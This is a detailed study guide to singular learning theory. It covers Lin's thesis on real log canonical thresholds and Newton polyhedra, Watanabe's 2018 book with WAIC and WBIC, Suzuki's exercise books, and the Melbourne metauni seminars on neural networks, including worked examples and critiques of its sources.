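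Lin's normalisation is a common source of mistakes. He calls ⟨u₁ − û₁, …, u_k − û_k⟩ the fiber ideal, and defines the RLCT of an ideal as the smallest pole of

ζ(z) = ∫ (f₁(w)² + … + f_r(w)²)^(−z/2) φ(w) dw.

The minus sign makes the poles positive, whereas Watanabe's are negative. The division by two means that **the RLCT of the fiber ideal is 2λ**, so a learner has to halve it to get Watanabe's learning coefficient. For example, a regular model with d parameters has an ideal with RLCT d. The multiplicity needs no conversion, though Lin writes it as θ. In his abstract, Lin omits the factor of two and equates the learning coefficient with the RLCT of the ideal, but Theorem 1.11 is correct.

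### Reading λ from a Newton polyhedron

For an ideal in two parameters, x and y, the Newton polyhedron is the convex hull of the points (a, b) for all monomials x^a·y^b that appear in members of the ideal. Multiplying a member by x or y gives another member, so the region extends indefinitely to the right and upwards. With d parameters, the polyhedron has d dimensions.

Starting from the origin, the diagonal (t, t, …, t) enters the region at t = l. Lin proves that if monomials generate the ideal, its RLCT at the origin is 1/l, so λ = 1/(2l) when the prior is positive at the origin. The multiplicity is the codimension of the face where the diagonal enters. In two dimensions, this is 1 on an edge and 2 at a corner.

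| Ideal | Diagonal enters at | Lin's RLCT | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ⟨x, y⟩ (regular) | (1/2, 1/2), on an edge | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| ⟨x², y⟩ | (2/3, 2/3), on an edge | 3/2 | 3/4 | 1 |
| ⟨xy⟩ (cross) | (1, 1), a corner | 1 | 1/2 | 2 |
| ⟨x⁴, x²y, xy³, y⁴⟩ | (8/5, 8/5), on an edge | 5/8 | 5/16 | 1 |

The last ideal is from Lin's slides. Its generator xy³ lies inside the region, so removing it would leave λ unchanged.

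A rough volume argument explains the rule. The box where x < ε^a and y < ε^b has area ε^(a+b). For a monomial x^p·y^q to stay below √ε throughout the box, pa + qb must be at least 1/2. The largest box satisfying this for every monomial in the ideal has the smallest possible a + b, and by linear programming duality this minimum is 1/(2l). For ⟨xy⟩ the only condition is a + b ≥ 1/2, so many boxes of different shapes share the largest area, and together they produce the extra logarithm.

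When the ideal has no monomial generators, the polyhedron gives an upper bound on its RLCT. Lin proves equality for ideals he calls sos-nondegenerate, where "sos" stands for sum of squares. The condition applies to each bounded face of the polyhedron. If only the terms of the generators whose exponents lie on that face are kept, the shortened generators must have no common zero at which every coordinate is non-zero.

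Lin's cautionary example, (x + y)² + y⁴, fails this test. Its ideal is ⟨x + y, y²⟩, and on the edge of the polyhedron from (1, 0) to (0, 1) only x + y remains, which vanishes at (1, −1). The polyhedron is the same as for ⟨x, y⟩, so it gives only the bound λ ≤ 1. Substituting v = x + y turns the function into v² + y⁴, which gives λ = 3/4, but finding good coordinates is still most of the work in computing λ.

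For the cusp in the previous section, the polyhedron gives the correct value of λ, 5/12, without the three blow-ups. Its corners are at (2, 0) and (0, 3), so the diagonal enters it at 6/5. However, w₁² − w₂³ vanishes at (1, 1), so the ideal is not sos-nondegenerate, and Lin's theorem alone shows only that λ is at most 5/12.

Lin also derives a bound that can be calculated without a picture. If the Fisher information matrix has rank r at a true parameter inside the parameter set, then λ ≤ (r + d)/4. At the centre of the cross, r = 0 and d = 2, so the bound is 1/2, which is the exact value of λ.

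True parameters on the boundary need separate treatment, which matters for probabilities because they can't go below 0 or above 1. In Lin's example, the function xy² near the origin has an RLCT of 2/3 on the wedge 0 ≤ x ≤ y and 1/2 on the wedge 0 ≤ y ≤ x.

### The integral Z(N)

Lin's slides open with an integral that looks harmless:

Z(N) = ∫₀¹∫₀¹ (1 − x²y²)^(N/2) dx dy.

It comes from a model with a hidden coin toss. Someone flips a coin with one blue side and one red side, then tosses a fair coin after blue or a possibly biased coin after red. An observer sees only the heads and tails. Let y be the probability of red and (1 + x)/2 the probability of heads for the coin tossed after red. The overall probability of heads is then (1 + xy)/2, which is 1/2 if that coin is fair or red never comes up. If exactly half of N tosses are heads, the marginal likelihood with a uniform prior is 2^(−N)·Z(N).

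Laplace's method fails because f = −½ log(1 − x²y²) is zero along both axes, as K is for the cross. The fiber ideal is ⟨xy⟩, so the table above gives λ = 1/2 and m = 2. Z(N) therefore shrinks like N^(−1/2) log N.

The constant needs only calculus here. Let t = xy. The area of the unit square where xy < t is t − t log t, so t has density −log t, and

Z(N) = ∫₀¹ (1 − t²)^(N/2)·(−log t) dt.

For large N only small t matters, and (1 − t²)^(N/2) is close to e^(−Nt²/2). Substituting t = s/√N gives

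Z(N) ≈ N^(−1/2) ∫₀^∞ e^(−s²/2)·(½ log N − log s) ds.

The integral of e^(−s²/2) from zero to infinity is √(π/2). Half of that is √(π/8), so the leading term is

Z(N) ≈ √(π/8)·N^(−1/2)·log N.

If f were instead the regular function (x² + y²)/2, the integral over the same square would be close to π/(2N), which is of order N^(−1).

| N | Z(N) | Leading term | Regular integral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.367 | 0.289 | 0.0157 |
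| 10,000 | 0.0657 | 0.0577 | 0.000157 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00945 | 0.00866 | 0.00000157 |

At N = 1,000,000, Z(N) is about six thousand times the regular integral, but its leading term is still 8% too low. Nearly all the difference comes from the −log s in the integrand, which adds √(π/8)·(γ + log 2)·N^(−1/2), where γ ≈ 0.577 is Euler's constant. The slides give different values for the smaller terms that disagree with direct integration, so only the leading term is reliable.

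Real tosses rarely split exactly in half, but data near a singular point behave much like data exactly on it, as with the small tanh network earlier. To make this point, Lin works out the integral when a fixed fraction q₁ > 1/2 of the tosses are heads, with q₂ = 1 − q₁. He gets

√(2πq₁q₂)·log(1/(2q₁ − 1))·N^(−1/2).

The log N factor is gone, but the constant grows without limit as q₁ approaches 1/2. Lin sets q₁ = 1/2 + 1/N and recovers N^(−1/2) log N with twice the correct constant. However, the formula was derived for fixed q₁, and this value is closer to 1/2 than sampling noise would usually produce. With q₁ = 1/2 + 1/√N, a more typical deviation for a fair coin, the formula gives the correct leading term, √(π/8)·N^(−1/2) log N.

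### The hospital data

Lin's main statistical example uses a 1989 data set from Evans, Gilula and Guttman, who compared how long 132 schizophrenic patients stayed in hospital with how often relatives visited.

| Visits | 2 to 10 years | 10 to 20 years | 20 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 43 | 16 | 3 |
| Rare | 6 | 11 | 10 |
| Never | 9 | 18 | 16 |

The model assumes two hidden groups of patients, with visits and length of stay independent within each group. It has nine parameters, one for the groups' relative sizes and two for each of four distributions. As a matrix, the table of probabilities is a weighted sum of two rank-one matrices, so its rank is at most two. Lin proves that λ is 5/2 if the true table has rank one and 7/2 for most tables of rank two. Zeros in certain cells raise λ to 4 or 9/2. The multiplicity is always 1.

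Lin applies the result to real data by treating the best-fitting distribution in the model as the true one. This is an approximation, because the observed table has rank three and lies outside the model, but the fitted counts differ from the observed ones by less than 0.13 in every cell. He had already computed the marginal likelihood exactly in chapter 2, and its negative logarithm is 273.19. The estimate with λ = 7/2 is 275.91, and the BIC gives 278.36. The two approximations therefore underestimate the marginal likelihood by factors of about 15 and 175.

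This comparison is less impressive than it looks. The BIC figure assumes eight parameters, although the model has nine and the slides print a penalty of (9/2) log N beside the same number. Using nine would give 280.80, a worse estimate. But the 3 × 3 probability tables of rank at most two form a set of dimension seven, and using seven in the BIC gives exactly Lin's estimate. The data therefore illustrate redundant parameters more than singularities. The rank-one case illustrates singularities better, because λ is 5/2 there and using dimension seven would still give 7/2. Lin's estimate is still off by 2.7, mostly because it omits the constant term.

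### Slides, problem sets and software

*Singular Learning*, Lin's resource page, links to the thesis and several sets of slides, including "Useful facts about RLCT" and "Computing resolutions: how and why". It also has slides and problem sets from a workshop at Notre Dame in May 2013. The problem sets are useful for people studying alone because the thesis has no exercises. The page also offers a library for the computer algebra system Macaulay2 that finds RLCTs from Newton polyhedra. The thesis describes two earlier libraries, one that uses Maple to compute exact integrals and one that uses a system called Singular to test nondegeneracy and find the RLCTs of monomial ideals.

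The slides are the easiest place to start. They compare an ideal with a vector space and a Gröbner basis with the row echelon form of a matrix, and they recommend *Ideals, Varieties, and Algorithms* by Cox, Little and O'Shea as background. The thesis requires more background. Readers should be comfortable with polynomial ideals and some commutative algebra, and the proofs also use manifolds and partitions of unity.

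Its organisation makes up for some of that difficulty. Lin states the main theorems in chapter 1 and applies them to the coin model before proving the results behind them. He computes the integral for the hospital data exactly in chapter 2 and approximates it in chapter 4, so the reader can see how good the approximation is. A reader who gets lost in a proof can usually go back to a small example and work through the computation.

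The thesis contains very little probability. Lin summarises the standard form of the log likelihood ratio, quotes Watanabe's theorem without proving that the noise converges, and says almost nothing about prediction error. A learner who wants to understand why λ governs learning still needs the 2009 book.

The methods are also far from handling modern neural networks. A linear network with Gaussian noise fits Lin's framework because its output depends on the weights only through the entries of a product of matrices, which are polynomials in the weights. A tanh network generally does not fit, because no fixed finite list of u's makes its outputs a regular model. Size is another obstacle. Even for nine parameters, Lin's proof has eleven cases, and he chooses new coordinates by hand in many of them. He reports that general resolution software takes extremely long on such models without similar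 tricks.

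## Watanabe's 2018 book, his Tokyo course and Suzuki's exercise book

Lin's methods find λ when the true distribution is known, but a statistician with real data doesn't know it. Watanabe's *Mathematical Theory of Bayesian Statistics* (2018), the green book, focuses more on quantities that can be computed from the data and a sample from the posterior. It also extends the theory to some problems in which no parameter gives the true distribution.

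### A different order

The book has ten chapters and about 300 pages.

| Chapter | Pages | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Definition of Bayesian statistics | 33 | Models, priors, posteriors, marginal likelihood |
| 2. Statistical models | 31 | Normal distribution, regression, neural network, mixtures |
| 3. Basic formula of Bayesian observables | 31 | Losses and the relations between them |
| 4. Regular posterior distribution | 35 | K approximately quadratic |
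| 5. Standard posterior distribution | 41 | K already a product of powers |
| 6. General posterior distribution | 29 | Resolution of singularities, general theorems |
| 7. Markov chain Monte Carlo | 23 | Metropolis and Gibbs sampling |
| 8. Information criteria | 35 | Choosing models and hyperparameters |
| 9. Topics in Bayesian statistics | 26 | Hypothesis tests, phase transitions, hierarchical models |
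| 10. Basic probability theory | 15 | Delta function, empirical processes |

The 2018 book introduces the mathematical background later than the 2009 book does. Resolution of singularities is one section of chapter 6, after about 170 pages of Bayesian statistics. Empirical processes, which had their own chapter in the 2009 book, are covered in a section at the back.

In chapters 4 to 6, Watanabe derives similar results three times, for increasingly difficult posteriors. The cross from earlier, w₁²w₂², belongs in chapter 5 because it is already a product of powers, while the cusp belongs in chapter 6 because it needs three blow-ups to reach that form. Someone who stops after chapter 5 will have seen where λ log n comes from without any algebraic geometry, but not why the formula holds for models in general.

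Timaeus notes in *Learn about SLT* that each chapter ends with many exercises. For people studying alone, this may be the biggest improvement on the 2009 book.

### WAIC

Chapter 3 comes before any discussion of the posterior's shape because it covers relations between losses that don't depend on that shape. The most useful of these leads to the widely applicable information criterion (WAIC), which estimates the loss on new data.

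Write E_w for an average over the posterior. The loss of Bayesian prediction on the training data is

T = −(1/n) Σ log E_w[p(Xᵢ|w)].

This is usually too optimistic about new data, because the posterior depends on the same points. The correction uses the functional variance V. For each data point, take the variance of log p(Xᵢ|w) over the posterior, and add up these variances. Watanabe (2010), in *Asymptotic Equivalence of Bayes Cross Validation and Widely Applicable Information Criterion*, gives the formula, which for the ordinary posterior is

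WAIC = T + V/n.

A learner might compute it by drawing 4,000 parameters from the posterior and tabulating log p(Xᵢ|w), with one row per draw and one column per data point. Each column gives one term of T, computed from the mean of the likelihoods, and one term of V, computed from the variance of their logarithms. The calculation doesn't require λ or the true distribution.

For example, suppose we model the data as normal with unknown mean and variance 1, and use a nearly flat prior. If the data really have variance 1, V is close to 1, the number of parameters, and the correction is the same as in Akaike's information criterion (AIC), the classical criterion for regular models. If the data have variance 4, V is close to 4, but AIC still adds only 1/n and underestimates the loss on new data.

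The reason WAIC works is surprisingly elementary. Let

g(α) = (1/n) Σ log E_w[p(Xᵢ|w)^α].

Then T = −g(1). The leave-one-out cross-validation loss, which scores each point using a posterior computed from the others, is g(−1), because removing a point from the posterior means dividing by its likelihood. Since g(0) = 0 and the second derivative of g at zero is V/n, a Taylor expansion gives

g(−1) − T = g(−1) + g(1) = V/n + g⁗(0)/12 + …

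The odd terms cancel. In a singular model that satisfies Watanabe's assumptions, the fourth derivative is of order 1/n², so WAIC and cross-validation agree up to that order on each sample, not just on average. Only the size of the fourth derivative depends on singular learning theory.

In general, V converges for large n to a random quantity whose mean is 2ν. Watanabe calls ν the singular fluctuation, and it is a separate invariant from λ. Learners can easily misread V as an estimate of 2λ; the two agree for large n in a regular, realisable problem, where both equal d. Watanabe also proves that the Bayesian error on new data and the cross-validation error add up to about 2λ/n, if each is measured relative to the best parameter's loss. Since 2λ/n is not random, the error on new data is unusually high on samples where the cross-validation error is unusually low, and the same is true of WAIC.

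### WBIC

The widely applicable Bayesian information criterion, WBIC, estimates the free energy. It uses a posterior at inverse temperature β, which is proportional to the prior times the likelihood raised to the power β. Smaller values of β spread the posterior out. Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, defines

WBIC = E_w^β[nLₙ(w)], with β = 1/log n.

A learner multiplies the log likelihood by β = 1/log n, runs the sampler, and averages the total loss nLₙ(w) over the draws. For 1,000 data points, β is about 0.145.

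This odd-looking temperature comes from an exact identity,

Fₙ = ∫₀¹ E_w^β[nLₙ(w)] dβ.

Computing the integral directly requires samples at many temperatures. But the average loss falls steadily as β rises, so it equals the integral at a single β*. Subtracting nLₙ(w₀) from both sides leaves an average excess loss of roughly λ/β once β is well above 1/n. Integrating λ/β from 1/n to 1 gives λ log n, which equals λ/β* when β* = 1/log n. Watanabe proves that β* log n converges to 1.

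WBIC matches only the main terms of the free energy. It lacks the log log n term, so for the cross it would be about 2.6 too high at a million data points, ignoring bounded terms. In some models it also has a random error of order √log n. Watanabe uses a property he calls parity to identify models where this error disappears. WBIC is therefore not a reliable way to detect the multiplicity.

The same paper has a good test case for a learner's code, a small neural network from the 2009 book with K = (ab + c)² + a²b⁴. Watanabe resolves this with four coordinate patches and gets λ = 3/4. Lin's approach is quicker. Setting c′ = ab + c turns K into c′² + (ab²)², whose terms involve separate variables and contribute 1/2 and 1/4 to λ. With data from this network, (WBIC − nLₙ(w₀))/log n should approach 3/4, though slowly. Lau and colleagues base their estimate of the LLC on the same kind of average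 as WBIC.

Computing both WAIC and WBIC generally requires running the sampler twice, because WAIC uses β = 1 and WBIC uses a different value. *An Asymptotic Equation Linking WAIC and WBIC in Singular Models* (2025) gives an equation for estimating WAIC from the WBIC run, but it holds only for large samples.

The criteria can also favour different models. On his web page *Bayesian Statistics for Unknown Uncertainty*, Watanabe explains that the loss on new data is the increase in free energy when one more point arrives. WBIC thus concerns the loss in predicting the whole data set from the prior, while WAIC concerns the loss in predicting the next point. He adds that the hyperparameter with the highest marginal likelihood does not minimise the expected loss on new data. In chapter 8 of the book, he therefore treats the two kinds of criterion separately, both for choosing models and for setting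 hyperparameters.

### Relatively finite variance

These results need an assumption about problems in which the model is wrong. Let w₀ be a best available parameter and f(x, w) = log [p(x|w₀)/p(x|w)]. The mean of f is the excess loss at w, which takes over the role of K(w). Relatively finite variance requires, first, that all the best parameters give the same distribution and, second, that for some constant c and every w,

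E[f²] ≤ c·E[f].

The mean of f measures how much worse w is than w₀, while the mean square measures how noisy the comparison is on a single data point. The inequality keeps the noise from swamping the difference near the best parameters. In the proof, it gives the bound that previously came from realisability, so u^k still divides f.

Watanabe had already assumed the inequality in his papers on WAIC and WBIC, though only near the best parameters. This restriction makes no difference on a compact set, because away from those parameters E[f] stays above some positive number and E[f²] is bounded.

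The condition holds if the problem is realisable or regular. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* covers a realisable model with Gaussian noise, for which E[f²] = K(2 + K). By compactness, K has a maximum M, so the condition holds with c = 2 + M.

A more interesting case is both singular and unrealisable. In the cusp example, the model gives y a variance of ½ and a mean of μ = w₁² − w₂³. Suppose that the true mean is zero but the true variance is 1, so that no parameter is correct. Then f = μ² − 2μy, and

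E[f] = μ², E[f²] = μ⁴ + 4μ².

The ratio is 4 + μ², which is bounded on a compact set. The condition holds, and λ is still 5/12.

The condition can also fail for a model with a single best parameter. Watanabe (2010), in *Asymptotic Learning Curve and Renormalizable Condition in Statistical Learning Theory*, takes data from a standard normal distribution in the plane and a normal model whose mean lies on the curve

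(a, √(a⁴ − a² + 1)).

The squared distance from the origin to this point is 1 + a⁴, so a = 0 is the best parameter and the excess loss is a⁴/2. Near a = 0, however, the curve almost follows the unit circle. Moving along the curve barely worsens the fit but changes the predictions in proportion to a, so E[f²] is about a². The ratio E[f²]/E[f] is about 200 at a = 0.1 and 20,000 at a = 0.01, so no constant c is large enough.

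The effect on the free energy is large. Up to smaller terms, the excess loss over the sample is

na⁴/2 − √n·a·ξ,

where ξ is a standard normal variable. The best fit to the data has a of order n^(−1/6), which lowers the free energy by an amount of order n^(1/3). With a million data points and ξ = 1, the reduction is about 60. Applying the usual formula with λ = 1/4 would instead give a penalty of about 3.5.

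Prediction doesn't necessarily get worse, though. The loss on new data approaches its limit at the rate n^(−2/3) instead of 1/n, but Watanabe's formula puts the expected loss of ordinary Bayesian prediction slightly below the loss of the best single parameter. This is possible because an average over several wrong distributions can be closer to the truth than any one of them. In this example, T + V/n is still a valid estimate of the expected loss, to order n^(−2/3). If the condition fails, a learner should therefore doubt the free energy formula first, since WAIC may still be useful.

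Watanabe stated the condition slightly differently in this paper and called it renormalisability. *Variational Bayesian Neural Networks via Resolution of Singularities* notes that the theory can proceed without the condition, but the technical work is much harder. *Estimation of the Learning Coefficient Using Empirical Loss* (2025) reserves the word "singular" for non-regular models with relatively finite variance, so under that definition the curve above is neither regular nor singular.

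### When the 2009 book is still necessary

According to *Learn about SLT*, the 2018 book proves most results but assumes some technical ones from the 2009 book. A reader can follow the regular case, the relations between losses, and the calculation for a product of powers without the earlier book.

The main gap is the step from a product of powers to general models. In the WBIC paper, Watanabe cites Theorem 6.1 of the 2009 book for the standard form of the log likelihood ratio, and Theorem 2.4 of the same book for the fact that λ and m don't depend on the choice of resolution. The WAIC paper relies on the 2009 book and a companion article for bounds showing that the higher derivatives of g are small. As noted earlier, the convergence of the noise is another reason to consult the 2009 book.

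The 2010 paper on renormalisability is also worth reading for anyone interested in misspecified models, and the extra argument takes less than a page. Readers who mainly want to compute the criteria can reasonably take all of this on trust, as long as they remember the assumptions.

### What Watanabe asked of his students

The publisher says the 2018 book offers "basic introductions for students, researchers, and users of Bayesian statistics", as well as for applied mathematicians. By contrast, in the syllabus for his graduate course *Statistical Learning Theory* (2021), taught in English in Tokyo, Watanabe warns seven times that the course is not an easy introduction. He devotes the first class to this warning.

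The prerequisites are calculus, complex function theory and probability. Algebraic geometry isn't among them, because the course teaches what it needs. The remaining 13 classes cover:

- probability theory (two classes)
- algebraic geometry (two)
- hyperfunctions, a kind of generalised function (two)
- probability on function spaces (two)
- likelihood and the partition function (two)
- free energy, generalisation loss and applications to statistics (one each)

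More than half the course comes before learning theory, in the same order as the 2009 book. The syllabus lists both books as references and has no set textbook. Watanabe recommends about 100 minutes of preparation and 100 minutes of review for each class, or nearly 47 hours in all. He assesses students through reports that require "mathematical proof and heavy calculation". The 2022 syllabus has the same text and schedule, with the lectures livestreamed.

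His reasons are partly personal. He writes that he worked at a company for eight years and came to think that what people there called practical was useless, and that modern mathematics was what helped in building new theory. The course is for people who want to build new theory.

The two descriptions conflict less than they seem to, because the book's chapters differ in difficulty. Chapters 1 to 3, 7 and 8 could suit a user of Bayesian statistics who knows calculus and probability. Chapters 5 and 6 are closer to the course, and calling them "basic" is misleading. The prerequisites in the syllabus are a better test of whether someone is ready for the proofs. About three hours of lectures on algebraic geometry are unlikely to be enough for anyone who doesn't also do the calculations at home.

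### Suzuki's 100 exercises

In the preface to *WAIC and WBIC with R Stan* (2023), Joe Suzuki, a statistician at Osaka University, recalls hearing Watanabe lecture in about 1999. He was confident in both Bayesian statistics and algebraic geometry, but he understood none of the talk. He expected to write the book in six months, but it took him a year because he found that he understood only the surface of the theory.

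The book uses Stan, a program for sampling from posteriors, with the programming language R. The 242-page *WAIC and WBIC with Python Stan* (2023) has the same nine chapters but uses Python instead of R. Chapter 1 is an informal overview, and the exercises follow the other eight.

| Chapter | Exercises | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1–13 | Priors, posteriors, regularity, exponential families |
| 3 | 14–26 | Metropolis-Hastings and Hamiltonian sampling, Stan |
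| 4 | 27–41 | Analytic functions, limit theorems, Fisher information |
| 5 | 42–53 | Regular models and their normal posteriors |
| 6 | 54–66 | AIC, BIC, WAIC, WBIC |
| 7 | 67–74 | Manifolds, singular points, Hironaka's theorem |
| 8 | 75–86 | Volume near the true parameters, general posterior, cross-validation |
| 9 | 87–100 | WBIC, learning coefficients, neural networks, mixtures |

Only eight exercises concern algebraic geometry, which fits Suzuki's view that the theory uses only a small part of the advanced mathematics it draws on. He mixes pencil-and-paper work with programming, so a learner can derive a criterion in one chapter and compute it with the supplied code. This combination is his main addition to Watanabe's book, in which one of the ten chapters covers sampling.

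Suzuki says the book suits anyone with first-year university statistics or some experience of using WAIC and WBIC. This seems optimistic for chapters 7 to 9, though he puts harder proofs in appendices and teaches the background in chapter 4. He says he would be happiest to reach people who had studied the theory before and failed, and they may be the book's best audience. He recommends that readers who struggle with mathematics copy out the propositions by hand, a method he credits to the mathematician Kunihiko Kodaira.

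Springer says the solutions are in the main text of Suzuki's book, but Suzuki explains that each chapter contains what a reader needs to solve the exercises, and that abbreviated solutions are on his website. There are also short videos for each chapter. Readers who want a full worked answer after every problem may be disappointed.

He criticizes how people use these criteria more than most authors do. He worries that many people simply replace AIC and BIC with WAIC and WBIC whenever a model is not regular, and he points out that the theory doesn't cover every such model. Watanabe's curve is a good example.

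### Deep networks, gradient training and alignment

Both books present neural networks as examples of statistical models. In Watanabe's second chapter, a neural network is one of six kinds of model. Suzuki's section "Application to Deep Learning" is about six pages long and belongs to a chapter on calculating learning coefficients. Neither book prepares a reader to estimate anything for a language model with billions of parameters.

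The samplers are part of the reason. Watanabe covers the Metropolis method, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, parallel tempering and Gibbs sampling, and Suzuki relies on Stan. Neither table of contents lists SGLD, the usual method for estimating the LLC of a large network. The standard versions of these samplers repeatedly evaluate the likelihood of the whole data set, and WAIC and WBIC require averages over the whole posterior. The computation is manageable for a mixture model with a few dozen parameters but enormous for a large network.

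Stochastic gradient training is also absent. In Watanabe's book, the sections on phase transitions and the discovery process in chapter 9 come closest. Both concern how a posterior changes as data accumulate, so "discovery" there does not mean a stage in a training run.

Neither table of contents mentions AI alignment, but Watanabe's web page does. He describes learning in deep networks there as a series of jumps from one singularity to another as the sample grows, and says this is why alignment needs algebraic geometry. He gives no argument there connecting those jumps to how a trained system behaves.

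## The Melbourne metauni seminars and student theses

Watanabe and Suzuki treat neural networks as one kind of model among several. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (October 2020), by six researchers in Melbourne including Daniel Murfet and Susan Wei, makes them the main subject. It aims to interest people who study deep learning in the theory. The 2023 journal version lists Wei first, so learners will find the paper cited under either Murfet or Wei.

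### What the 2020 paper teaches

Murfet and colleagues introduce λ as the exponent of ε in the volume of the parameter region where K < ε. In the cases they call minimally singular, K is a sum of d′ squares near a true parameter, with d′ smaller than d. λ is then d′/2, half the number of directions that change the model. Neural networks generally don't have this form, so 2λ need not be a whole number, but Murfet and colleagues still regard 2λ as the right count of effective parameters.

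This helps with the popular idea that deep networks generalise well when training ends in a flat minimum, meaning one with low curvature. The valley K = 10,000·w₁² curves much more sharply in w₁ than the bowl K = w₁² + w₂². Yet on the unit square, at ε = 1/1,000,000, the valley has about 13 times as much area where K < ε, because its K does not depend on w₂. Once ε is small, the exponent of ε in the formula for this area matters more than the curvature.

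The experiments are less convincing. In one, the authors fitted small networks, froze all but the last two layers, and sampled the 18 weights in those layers from their posterior. The error on new data was roughly proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of training examples, and the slope estimates a learning coefficient. Sampling had a lower slope than the single best fit in all four architectures, with 3.1 against 5.3 in one and 9.7 against 10.7 in another. The Laplace approximation, which replaces the posterior with a normal distribution, did far worse, as the authors predicted. But they had also expected it to be sound for the last layer alone, and its slopes there were above 1,000, so singularities are probably not the whole explanation for its poor results.

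In another experiment, the authors estimated λ for a network with 21 parameters and five hidden ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. The estimates were 0.526, 0.540 and 0.555 when the true function used three, four and five such units, respectively. The authors conclude that λ rises with the complexity of the true function, which is plausible, but the differences between successive estimates are smaller than most of the reported standard deviations.

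The estimates also look much too low. In the five-unit case, each unit switches on along a different line through the input square. The derivatives of the output with respect to the 21 parameters then satisfy only five linear relations, one per unit, because scaling a unit's incoming weights and bias up and its outgoing weight down leaves the output unchanged. K is therefore quadratic in the other 16 directions, and λ should be 8. The paper mentions this value and takes the low estimate as evidence that K is not quadratic. More likely, the sampler did not measure how K behaves near the true parameters. The paper recommends small networks with known coefficients as benchmarks, and a learner should test any code on those first.

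### A seminar inside Roblox

metauni is a volunteer community that Murfet and others founded in January 2021. It meets in three-dimensional spaces on the game platform Roblox, with voice chat, and organises itself on Discord. Speakers write on shared boards, and people can also open a board on the web with a key. Recordings go on YouTube.

Murfet's learning seminar on Watanabe's theory became one of metauni's regular events. The recordings are titled *Singular learning theory* with a number and a subject, and most last between one and two hours. The last column of the table below lists the texts that cover each subject.

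| Seminars | Subjects | Closest text |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | What learning is, Fisher information, networks and the posterior | 2009 book, chapter 1 |
| 4, 6, 8 | From analytic to algebraic, Gröbner bases | Spencer Wong's thesis |
| 5, 7, 10 | Density of states, free energy, partition function | 2009 book, chapters 4 and 6 |
| 9 | Regularly parametrised models | Lin's thesis |
| 12, 13 | Main theorems 1 and 2 | 2009 book, chapter 6 |
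| 16 | Geometry of tanh networks | Matthew Farrugia-Roberts's thesis |
| 17, 19 | Entropy, learning curves and renormalisability | Watanabe's papers of 2010 |
| 20–22 | Scaling laws, in-context learning, open problems | Current research |
| 23 | Newton diagrams | Lin's thesis |
| 24 | Farrugia-Roberts on his thesis | The thesis itself |
| 25 | Jet schemes | Algebraic geometry literature |

The first thirteen seminars follow the book's argument for the free energy formula. The last two of these, which together run nearly three hours, are named after the book's main theorems on the standard form and the free energy. The seminars introduce the density of states before finishing the algebra, so viewers learn early why volume matters.

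Judging by the titles, the largest omission is chapter 5 of the book. None of seminars 1 to 10, 12 and 13 is about empirical processes, so that step still requires the book. The titles in the table also don't include WAIC, hypothesis tests or Markov chain sampling, and tanh networks replace Watanabe's mixtures and hidden Markov models.

The additions are mostly algebraic. One example is jets, which are curves through a point, recorded only up to a fixed power of the curve's parameter. Mircea Mustață showed that the dimensions of the sets of jets along which a function vanishes determine its complex log canonical threshold. This gives a way to compute the complex threshold without blow-ups, but it doesn't directly give the real threshold that Watanabe needs.

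### From an analytic K to a polynomial one

Hironaka's theorem works for any analytic K. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) gives a typical condition for K to be analytic: the log density ratio has a power series in the parameters that converges in mean square over the data. This is enough to prove that λ exists. Lin stresses in *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals* (2010) that finding its value is much easier with polynomials, but his method generally doesn't cover tanh networks.

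Seminars 4 and 8 are labelled parts one and three of a series on a way around this. If seminar 6 is part two, the series takes about three hours. Simply truncating the Taylor series of K doesn't work, because the result can be negative even though K never is. For K = (w₁ − w₂²)², the terms up to degree three are w₁² − 2w₁w₂², which is negative when w₁ = w₂² and w₂ ≠ 0.

A safer way is to expand the network's output in powers of its input. Take two hidden units without biases,

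f(x, w) = a₁·tanh(b₁x) + a₂·tanh(b₂x),

with Gaussian noise of unit variance and a true function of zero. Let the inputs have a positive density between −1 and 1, and let the weights lie in the same range. The series tanh z = z − z³/3 + 2z⁵/15 − … then converges, and

f = P₀x − P₁x³/3 + 2P₂x⁵/15 − …, with Pₖ = a₁b₁^(2k+1) + a₂b₂^(2k+1).

Each Pₖ is a polynomial in the weights, but there are infinitely many of them. Hilbert's basis theorem guarantees that finitely many generate the same ideal as the whole list. In this case the first two are enough, because

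P₂ = (b₁² + b₂²)·P₁ − b₁²b₂²·P₀.

The same rule gives P₃ from P₂ and P₁, and so on. Replacing every later polynomial with its combination of P₀ and P₁, and collecting terms, gives

f = P₀·g₀(x, w) + P₁·g₁(x, w).

Here g₀ starts with x and has no x³ term, while g₁ starts with −x³/3 and has no x term, so neither is a multiple of the other.

Now K = ½E[f²], so at each w it is a quadratic form in the two numbers P₀ and P₁. The form is positive definite because g₀ and g₁ are linearly independent. Its coefficients depend continuously on w, and the weights range over a compact set, so there are positive constants c and C with

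c·(P₀² + P₁²) ≤ K ≤ C·(P₀² + P₁²).

As in Lin's argument, K therefore has the same learning coefficient and multiplicity as P₀² + P₁², which is a polynomial.

Collecting the terms is the delicate step, because infinitely many combinations have to add up to convergent series. In the example, the rule for the Pₖ keeps their coefficients small enough. Hilbert's theorem doesn't help with this in general, since it doesn't identify the generators or bound the coefficients. Gröbner bases, the subject of seminar 6, provide a systematic way to find the combinations by dividing one polynomial by several others, but convergence still needs a proof.

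The argument extends to networks with H hidden units, where the first H polynomials are enough. A true function a₀·tanh(b₀x) can be treated as one more unit with fixed weights −a₀ and b₀. Biases complicate the argument because the coefficients of the powers of x may no longer be polynomials in the weights. *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (2025) gives a more general theorem for functions that are polynomials in the input, with a remark that the same finiteness property extends it to analytic functions. The list of generators is then still finite, but some may be analytic functions that aren't polynomials. The argument doesn't cover ReLU networks, because K need not be analytic for them.

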